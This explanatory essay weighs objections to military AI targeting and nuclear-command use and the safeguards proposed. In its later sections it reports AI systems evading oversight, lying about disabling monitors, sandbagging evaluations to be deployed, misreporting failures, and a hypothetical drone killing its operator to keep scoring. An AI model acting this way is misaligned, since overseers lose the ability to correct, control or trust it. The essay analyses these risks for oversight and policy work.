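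Software can also have the same weaknesses as the people it is meant to help. Many battlefield sensors use infrared, in which coloured symbols are hard to see, so a program that searches the same images for a red cross may miss it too. In Kabul, an alert about people near the car could have prompted a pause, but it would not have corrected the belief that the driver was a bomber. Correcting that belief would have required software that recognised the aid office and treated his visit there as evidence that he was not a bomber.

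RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) similarly suggested that foundation models could fill gaps in human attention that lead to civilian harm. These are proposals, and there are few measured comparisons of people and AI on real targeting work. In the best-known one, from 2024, human analysts did better than Maven, though that comparison is now old.

People can also improve without AI. After CNA's analysts studied the Afghan incidents in 2009, commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. The rate of harm per operation also fell where it could be measured. When the analysts noticed in January 2011 that the rate was rising again for several types of operation, headquarters changed its procedures and the rate came back down. A fair test of AI would therefore compare it with well-run human targeting, including the kind of civilian-harm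 staff that the Pentagon cut before the Minab strike.

### The Pentagon's case for moving fast

Waiting for better software also carries risks, and the Pentagon thinks they are the greater danger. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which AI researchers usually take to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. "Imperfect alignment" may therefore include ordinary errors or only misbehaviour.

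The strategy tells officials to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. And it orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to activities including data sharing, hiring, and testing and certification. For testing, that could mean removing whatever slows the tests down, which would help reliability, or cutting back the tests themselves, which would harm it.

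Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how reliable the AI is. This is slightly unfair, because the department's strategy also includes measures of "mission impact". But it does not require anyone to report an error rate, and an office that must report its speed every month has an obvious reason to focus on speed.

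The argument for haste is strongest when delay would lead to deaths, such as when a ship has to defend itself against a swarm of drones. Bateman suggests that AI might one day give Taiwan a month or two to hold off a Chinese invasion. The argument is much weaker for a fixed site like the compound in Minab, which had been on American lists for years. Taking another week to check it would probably have done little harm. The strategy covers both urgent and non-urgent work, from office tasks to the kill chain, and its general claim about risk does not distinguish between them.

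### How quickly AI is improving

Critics' evidence about accuracy also goes out of date quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, and by summer it was 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test, which compares AI models with people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

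Progress on longer, messier work is also fast, but from a lower starting point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, so the AI still fell short of that standard on about five projects in six.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), gives an idea of why. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. While running an experiment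 on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A targeting program could make the same kind of mistake by treating a gap in its data as a fact about the world. This happened in the Israeli estimates of how many people remained in a building, where residents were counted as absent if their phones were dead. Better models may still make this mistake, because avoiding it requires the software to detect a fault in its own set-up.

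The forecasting and office results are compatible. A forecasting problem has a clear question, a single number as the answer and a result that everyone eventually learns. The models in Epoch's tests were also better at well-defined work than at open-ended judgment. Targeting includes both, since counting vehicles is well defined but deciding whether a man is a fighter often isn't. None of these tests involved an enemy trying to fool the model.

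The pace of improvement is the best argument for the Pentagon's 30-day rule. A command that had kept its mid-2025 forecasting bots for a year would have missed nearly all of the gains. But the rule leaves little time to learn how a new model fails. To infer an error rate below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 error-free cases, which means checking 100 a day. They could do that with translated text messages, but hardly with pictures of camouflaged launchers, which are difficult to collect. An older model that makes somewhat more mistakes may be safer for such work if its users know what those mistakes are.

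### Why a better average may not be enough

Critics can reply that average accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose analysts order 1,000 strikes and get 50 wrong, killing two civilians each time, or 100 in all. Software ordering the same number gets only ten wrong. Nine of its mistakes kill two civilians each, but the tenth hits a shelter and kills 150. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 99%, but civilian deaths have risen from 100 to 168. People also make rare, disastrous mistakes, as they did at Kunduz. The critics' reply would be decisive if AI's rare mistakes were usually worse than people's, but nobody has shown that they are.

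Another worry is that many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten headquarters each have an analyst with a 10% chance of mistaking a new type of ambulance for a military truck. On average, one of the ten will get it wrong, and the others may correct that one. If all ten instead rely on the same model, and it has a 10% chance of making this mistake, then most likely none of them will get it wrong, but there is a 10% chance that all of them will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a second headquarters can no longer catch the first one's error. This matters for a platform as widely used as Maven, which CSIS estimates has roughly 80,000 users.

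Copies are also easier to correct, because developers who find the fault can fix them all with one update, while retraining thousands of analysts takes years. Using several companies' models would spread the risk, provided they don't share the same faults. The Pentagon already intends to stop relying on a single supplier of language models, though mainly because of its dispute with Anthropic.

Improvement in AI does least to answer the reply about volume, because the number of errors can rise with the number of decisions even while the error rate falls. The rates in this table are invented.

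| Strikes | Share that are mistakes | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The software in the third row has a fifth of the error rate of the analysts in the first, but it leads to twice as many mistaken strikes because it allows ten times as many strikes. The error rate would have to fall to less than a tenth of the analysts' rate to reduce the number of mistaken strikes. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold rise in strikes on the first day of the Iran war. An official quoted in Manson's book said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If those gains multiply, and an army uses all the extra speed to strike more targets, a 10% error rate would have to fall below 0.2% for mistaken strikes to decrease.

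If the army would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, the software would have prevented 80 of the analysts' 100 mistakes. Commanders can also choose to spend the time saved on checking. In Afghanistan, commanders tracked both the number of civilians harmed and the rate per operation, and reduced both. A model's accuracy does not determine how an army will use it.

### What better models would fix

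Better models would remove the simplest version of the objection, that the tools are usually too inaccurate to use. Heidy Khlaaf's low accuracy figures count against particular tools at a particular time. If a tool made fewer and less deadly mistakes than a well-trained team on the same targets in real conditions, and using it did not lead the army to strike more often, rejecting it as unreliable would lead to more deaths.

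The objection that errors are unpredictable would weaken only if models also became more consistent in unfamiliar conditions or better at detecting their own likely errors. Missy Cummings's proposed ban already allows for such improvements.

Errors that users cannot see may become a bigger problem. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. An analyst can learn to check whether a cited report exists, but will find it much harder to guard against a flaw that even experienced users struggle to describe, especially in a tool they trust because it is usually right.

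More accurate software would not stop a commander from knowingly accepting many civilian deaths, as reporting on Gaza suggests some commanders did. It also would not soon resolve the objection to AI in nuclear command, because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm on an ordinary day would still be false.

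## How do these arguments differ from those about autonomy and loss of control?

Better software would weaken the objection that AI makes mistakes its users do not catch. It would do much less to answer two other objections to military AI. One is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it chooses. The other is that a capable AI system may pursue goals its operators did not intend. Campaigners and journalists often mix these three objections together because the same drone can prompt any of them.

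Suppose Christo, the man with a score of seven, is a shopkeeper, and an analyst approves a strike on him because software has mistaken him for a fighter. The error objection covers this case. Now suppose he is a fighter, and a drone finds and kills him with no person involved after its launch. The drone has made no mistake, but according to the autonomy objection, the army has still wronged him.

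Finally, suppose developers trained the software to maximise the number of fighters killed. It can tell civilians from fighters, but it begins to record dead civilians as fighters because that raises its total. Researchers call such a system misaligned. The loss-of-control objection is that people may one day be unable to correct or stop a system like this.

| | Error | Autonomy | Loss of control |
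|---|---|---|---|
| What it objects to | Software is wrong and people believe it | A machine decides to kill a person | A capable system pursues ends nobody intended |
| What would remove it | Very few errors, or reviewers who catch them | A person who really makes each decision | Good evidence that the system shares its operators' aims, or that they can always stop it |
| Whom it holds responsible | Developers, and the commanders who use the tool | Perhaps nobody, which is part of the complaint | Mainly developers, and whoever gives the system access and powers |
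| Remedy it favours | Testing, limits on use, or a halt until tools improve | A treaty that bans some weapons and regulates others | Alignment research, monitoring, and limits on access and powers |

One organisation can make more than one of these arguments. In its June 2026 briefing on decision support, Human Rights Watch based its case mostly on poor testing, speed and automation bias, and called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It left autonomous weapons out of the briefing and wants a separate treaty on them. Governments have not agreed to negotiate one. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a November 2026 conference in Geneva without a mandate for talks on a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

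### If the system were perfectly accurate

The error objection would no longer apply if software never mistook a civilian for a fighter. Even an analyst who approved every name on the screen would not approve a wrong one. Civilians could still die beside lawful targets, as they reportedly did in Gaza, but the commander's policy would be at fault.

According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the autonomy objection based on human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors, because it concerns how someone comes to be killed and is "not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes." On this view, a machine cannot understand what a life is worth or hold back out of compassion, as a person can, and it treats its target as data points that developers defined long before the attack. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police also violate rights,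 sometimes egregiously, but replies that people are at least capable of respecting them.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow also deliberately excludes error. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that chooses to bomb soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned buyers about the risk, and could not have predicted what the machine would learn from experience. The officer who launched it did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but not responsible enough to blame. He thinks respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons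 would be wrong.

This responsibility gap covers fewer systems than people often assume. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who uses it is responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. So an army that knows its software wrongly flags one person in 20 cannot say that nobody is to blame. A senior commander could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a more independent machine did. Sparrow objects that it would be unfair to punish people for choices they could not control, but officers who volunteered for the role would have less reason to complain.

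Sparrow later conceded more about accuracy, accepting in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons might identify targets more reliably than people do in restricted settings, such as attacks on aircraft or submarines in a defined area. He still opposes them, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but most people think it is wrong because it expresses contempt. Sparrow believes that sending a robot to kill also expresses contempt, and cites public hostility to the idea as evidence.

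A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones. Sparrow concedes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who will die. His answer depends heavily on how people feel about robots, and those feelings might change if the weapons became familiar. The dignity argument does not depend on error rates, but it loses support if the public stops sharing the intuition behind it.

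Some arguments against autonomous weapons would no longer apply if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Human Rights Watch also argues that machines would misread human behaviour, misjudge when force is necessary and discriminate against minorities because of biased data. These objections are about errors, so better software could weaken them. Since 2021, the Red Cross has separated such objections from those that would apply even to accurate weapons. That year it recommended one ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and another on those that target people. Engineers might one day make the first ban unnecessary by building weapons that behave predictably, but this would not remove the reason for the second.

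Accuracy does not remove the loss-of-control objection either, and may strengthen it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describe three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A system that understands a battlefield perfectly comes closer to meeting the first condition.

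The two kinds of argument overlap if "accurate" means doing what people want. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, so a disobedient system is also unreliable. Their report still discusses reliability and loss of control separately, because a system can fail today simply by being wrong, whereas severe loss-of-control scenarios would require much greater abilities and sophisticated ways of evading oversight.

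### If a person approved every strike

Requiring human approval removes the simplest version of the autonomy objection, because a weapon that waits for permission is not autonomous. The error objection remains, since it is about people approving the machine's mistakes. In 2007 Sparrow thought human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He predicted that militaries would not be able to rely on it for longer, because a weapon that waits for permission will lose to one that does not, and an enemy can jam the link to the operator.

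He also saw a problem with approval. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down an aircraft because its icon was wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. Analysts who use Maven or Lavender are in much the same position.

Some campaigners also apply the dignity argument to decision support. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and using the data to make decisions that harm them. Christo's score of seven fits that definition even if an analyst spends a week on his case. But a paper file of phone records might fit it too, and the campaign accepts that using data about people is not always a problem. The argument is more convincing when the analyst merely confirms the score, because then nobody has considered Christo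 as a person.

Whether human approval answers the autonomy objection therefore depends partly on the evidence about automation bias, which is mixed. An officer who examines each case, as the Israeli military says its analysts do, has made the decision, but one who spends 20 seconds listening for a man's voice has made it only formally. Human Rights Watch asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated", a demand that applies to how people work as much as to software.

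Approval also gives some protection against loss of control, because a system that cannot fire by itself can do less harm. But that protection depends on the quality of the information the person receives. According to Bengio and colleagues, models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. A targeting system that behaved this way could get a strike approved by leaving out the evidence against it, which would look to the officer like an ordinary omission.

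Nuclear specialists make a similar point about promises to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* warns that this language leaves several dangers unaddressed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists three separate sources of nuclear risk: miscalculation by machines, accidents caused by AI, and the bypassing of human "firebreaks", the points at which a person can stop a crisis from escalating. A rule that protects firebreaks does not prevent miscalculation or accidents.

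### Automated nuclear launch

A system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself is a useful test case because making it more accurate might not make it safer. The closest known example is the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a bunker, so even this system left the last step to a person.

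In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ask why a state might remove the person who makes the nuclear launch decision. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The prospect of retaliation would not deter a computer unless someone programmed it to take that into account. A leader can therefore make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer and giving up the power to back down.

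*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, with more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, and others read that people would control it. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It also made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. The effects are modest and come from survey answers, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis.

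Now suppose the system's sensors are perfect, and it launches only if NATO really does intervene. The unreliability objection no longer applies, but the system would start a nuclear war even if the leader who switched it on had changed his mind. The autonomy objection applies in full, because nobody decides at the moment of launch. This isn't loss of control in the usual sense, because the leader gave up control on purpose and the computer is doing exactly what its makers intended.

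Requiring a person to approve the launch would remove most of this danger, but it would also defeat the purpose of the system, because the enemy could again hope that the person would refuse. Targeting software is different because an army can slow it down without making it useless.

The risk of error might even help a leader who wants to frighten an opponent. Members of the public, though not MPs, thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear could make the threat more effective. They still oppose such systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias. A leader who is losing a war might accept those risks, so warning him that the system could fail may not dissuade him.

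### The drone that did not kill its operator

A story about a rogue drone that spread around the world in 2023 shows how easily people confuse these objections. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, and the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

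None of this had happened, even in a simulation. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, Hamilton acknowledged that he "misspoke" and had been describing a hypothetical case from outside the military. Jack Shanahan, who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said it could not have happened the way Hamilton described. He thought the story had still done damage, because it had confirmed the worst fears of people who do not trust the military with AI.

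The imaginary drone recognises missile sites correctly, so it does not illustrate the error objection. A person approves or forbids each strike, so it does not begin as an autonomous weapon either. The fault is in the scoring, which rewards destroying missile sites but not obeying orders. Penalising one form of disobedience only makes the drone more likely to disobey in another way. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers give a system poorly represents what they want.

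Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that software trained by trial and error often does surprising things. More often this is because it follows its instructions literally or finds a loophole in the scoring, and rarely because it has understood its situation and turned on its controller. His example is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

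Unlike the drone, the Tetris program existed, so it is better evidence. It suggests that a system can defeat its makers' purpose without hostile intent, which is closer to an accident than a rebellion. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, said her first reaction to the drone story was that this is why the military tests in simulation. Someone worried about brittle image detectors would say the same.

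### Where the arguments meet

In practice it can be hard to tell a mistake from disobedience, for example when an AI agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken the software that monitors its work and then falsely denies having done so.

On one reading, the agent misunderstood the limits of its instructions, and its denial was a false statement of the kind language models often make. On the other, it switched off the monitoring because it was in the way and then hid the fact. An experiment could help separate the two. If agents switched off monitoring just as often when it did not interfere with their task, misunderstanding would be the better explanation. If they did so mainly when it blocked them, the behavior would look more purposeful. An army would have a problem either way, since weaker monitoring also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find.

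Systems that act can fail in a way that resembles brittleness. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a shortcut, like a detector that recognises tanks by the pale sand around them. Unlike a brittle detector, which produces a wrong label, the agent moves competently towards the wrong goal.

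Another link is that language models increasingly recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that some models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 generated reasoning about whether the task might be a test of alignment and whether to sabotage its answers in order to be deployed.

A model that can recognize tests is harder to certify as reliable, because its test results may understate how often it fails in the field. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 cases it classifies as tests and 1 of every 100 it does not, and it classifies 90% of the testers' cases as tests. The testers would measure about 1.9 dangerous answers per 1,000. If the model classified no field cases as tests, the true rate there would be 10 per 1,000. These numbers are invented, and a model may behave the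 same either way, but testers would have to show that it does, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. A simple vehicle detector does not create this difficulty, because it cannot recognize a test.

The most direct overlap is between automation bias and what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying on AI for too many decisions. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human oversight. A headquarters whose officers approve every recommendation has already moved towards passive loss of control, even if the software has no aims of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that people will lose control more through models gradually gaining influence over decisions than through a single dramatic event.

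### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of unreliable military AI think that fears about rogue systems make their work harder. Heidy Khlaaf argued this in the August 2026 interview about her joint report with Airwars. Safety engineers ask whether a system is accurate and fit for its purpose, but AI companies, she said, have redefined safety as whether their models are autonomous, have intentions or are conscious. She thinks this also shifts blame from the companies to the software. She said that "AI only does what we tell it to do," so she believes its designers and the people who deploy it are always accountable.

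Her example of a present harm is a mundane translation error. Israeli software that translated intercepted Arabic confused a word for "payment" with one for "payload", and people went onto a target list as a result. Someone caught the mistake. Testing the software on ordinary conversations about money might have prevented it, but a theory of machine intentions would not have helped.

There is some evidence for the charge. *Mind the Gap*, which Khlaaf co-wrote, argues that governments focused on the wrong danger when they regulated models. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI. Keating contrasts the Chinese ship case, in which an analyst using AI produced a false report, with the previous weeks' headlines about superintelligent software. He suggests that the bigger risk may come from how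 people behave when they work with AI.

But that report still concludes that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical uses require, which supports Khlaaf's case. It also states that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control. That judgment dates from February 2026, when the report described agents as failing on longer tasks, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

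The charge also does not explain the targeting failures very well. The Pentagon cut its testing office to save money and buy weapons faster, and in its AI strategy it accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. In Minab, nobody corrected an old record. Israeli commanders reportedly relaxed their checks because they wanted more targets. None of these failures seems to have come from too much concern about rogue AI. Concern about catastrophe also does not always displace concern about error. Anthropic warns about both, and it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons because its models were not reliable enough.

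Khlaaf's point about blame is harder to dismiss. A general who says "the AI went rogue" is making an excuse, much like one who blames a hallucination. But researchers who worry about loss of control do not have to talk this way. Bengio and colleagues define deception and similar abilities by a system's observable behavior, without assuming that it is conscious, and they trace misalignment to how developers set goals and train models. Khlaaf herself says that people often specify an AI system's tasks imprecisely. On this account, the drone in Hamilton's story would have done what its scoring rewarded, and the people who wrote the scoring would have been responsible for the operator's death.

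## Which safeguards have been proposed or adopted, and do they answer the objection?

Most safeguards governments have adopted require a person to approve an attack or a nuclear launch. This does little to answer the unreliability objection, which is about people approving a machine's mistakes. Testing, disclosure and limits on pace would address the objection more directly, but as of late 2026 they are mostly proposals.

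The objection rests on four premises: the tool makes mistakes at an unknown rate, its users miss those mistakes, speed and volume multiply them, and armies cannot undo a death and usually cannot trace it to the tool. A safeguard answers the objection to the extent that it makes one of these premises false.

### Promises about nuclear launch

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. As Shanahan points out, the paper does not mention AI, but its wording is broader than that of the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covers only authorising and carrying out a launch. "Informing" a decision could include summarising satellite pictures for a president. But "involvement" requires little, since an analyst who pastes a chatbot's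 summary into a report is involved. The US State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, then removed it before publication.

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. The declaration does not ban any particular system. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against.

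None of these promises stops a false report from reaching a leader. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps it interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI is consistent with every promise above because it involves analysis, not launch authority. Shanahan expects errors to arrive through this kind of analysis.

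In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to it. He wants them to discuss automatic "firebreaks", technical blocks that would prevent AI from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. Such a block could stop an AI agent from sending an order, but not from mistaking bridge trucks for missile launchers. His proposal to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation would do more to address errors, because leaders would have time to check a warning.

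### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to the Department of Defense. The official in charge of the revision told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

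The directive has two weaknesses as an answer to the unreliability objection. It does not define "appropriate", and it governs weapons, whereas most of the disputed cases involve software that recommends targets or summarises intelligence.

Its future is also uncertain. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. That was probably premature, because on June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and he would be unlikely to do that if its central rule had already lapsed. Trump's memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while "maintaining rigorous oversight", but does not specify who would provide the oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment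 in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

A directive is also easier to set aside than a law. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The group based its argument on the unreliability of current AI.

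### What witnesses told Congress

Oliverio reported that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. They were apparently speaking at a hearing on human rights and military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for that hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five people, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None of them represented the Pentagon, and the commission does not write legislation.

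The testimony is therefore an argument by outside experts, several of them campaigners, and adds no new evidence about how often reviewers fail, on which the research is mixed. But the witnesses identified a real gap in the rules. It is much easier to write a law that requires a signature than one that requires the signer to have had the time and evidence to refuse.

### The defence act for 2027

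Congress may soon write some of these rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft in June by 18 to 9. The draft would require a commander or operator to understand the context in which an autonomous weapon or military AI system operates, and to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate any use of force by that system. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

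The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). The bill is vaguer about safeguards, but it would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Maven would then come under the same policy as weapons that fire by themselves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change."

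None of this is law yet. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. Negotiators from both chambers still have to agree on a single text, which Congress usually votes on in December or January. No final text appears to have come out by early December.

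Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the most detailed comparison of the drafts, finds that nearly all the Senate proposals treat human judgment as the main protection, but none specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. The Senate draft does require operators to train in questioning and overriding an AI system's output. This training is meant to address the objection's premise that users miss mistakes, though in experiments, simply warning users that the machine makes mistakes has had little effect.

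### Testing and fail-safe reviews

Testing addresses the premise that nobody knows the error rate. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent test office check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which is the right kind of test for software that can fail when conditions change. But the office has lost most of its staff since 2025, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. If Congress gives the office more work and far less money, the tests may be little more than a formality.

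The bills also leave open what a system must achieve to pass. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill has the clearest standard. The defence secretary could waive its ban on autonomous killing only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing a similar job. To apply this standard, the Pentagon would first have to measure how often its own people err, which would be useful in itself, since it has rarely done so. But the standard does not account for the number of strikes, so faster software could meet it and still cause more mistaken ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present, which would help show how many false positives the base rate produces.

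Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, proposes fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she argues that every nuclear state should extend these reviews to AI, including AI in intelligence analysis and cyber operations. She writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

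A review of this kind could not establish that a warning system is accurate enough, because real attacks are too rare to test against. It would be better at finding design faults. In the invented case of the bridge trucks, reviewers who traced each warning back to its origin would discover the shared detector, even without knowing any error rate. They could then insist on a second, independent source.

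Reviews go out of date, however. Williams acknowledges that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including the assumptions that systems behave as designed and that testers can validate them. If the armed forces receive new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth's strategy intends, a review held every few years would mostly describe software that has since changed. Reviewers would have to assess each new version of a model that feeds nuclear warning systems, or the command would have to keep using an older version until they finished.

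### Labels and records

Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in nuclear assessments would require fewer resources. Disclosure is meant to stop readers from trusting AI-generated text as much as they would trust an analyst's, but it does not make the software more accurate.

It is hard to decide which reports need a label. A rule limited to nuclear assessments would not cover a report on a shipping route that a planner quotes six months later. The label would have to go on every AI-assisted report and stay with any paragraph copied from it.

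A label gives readers a reason to look twice if 5% of reports carry it, but if 90% do, it barely separates one report from another, and officers may pass over it as commanders reportedly passed over the warnings about old data before the Minab strike. Labeling the particular claims that came from a model would be more useful. Shanahan also wants studies that map where AI could influence nuclear decisions, so that leaders know the main places before a crisis, because there may be no time to ask during one.

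Records, by contrast, are meant to let investigators trace a death to its cause. The Senate draft would require systems to keep the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill has a similar reporting programme. If such records had existed in 2024, the US military might have been able to determine whether AI was involved in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

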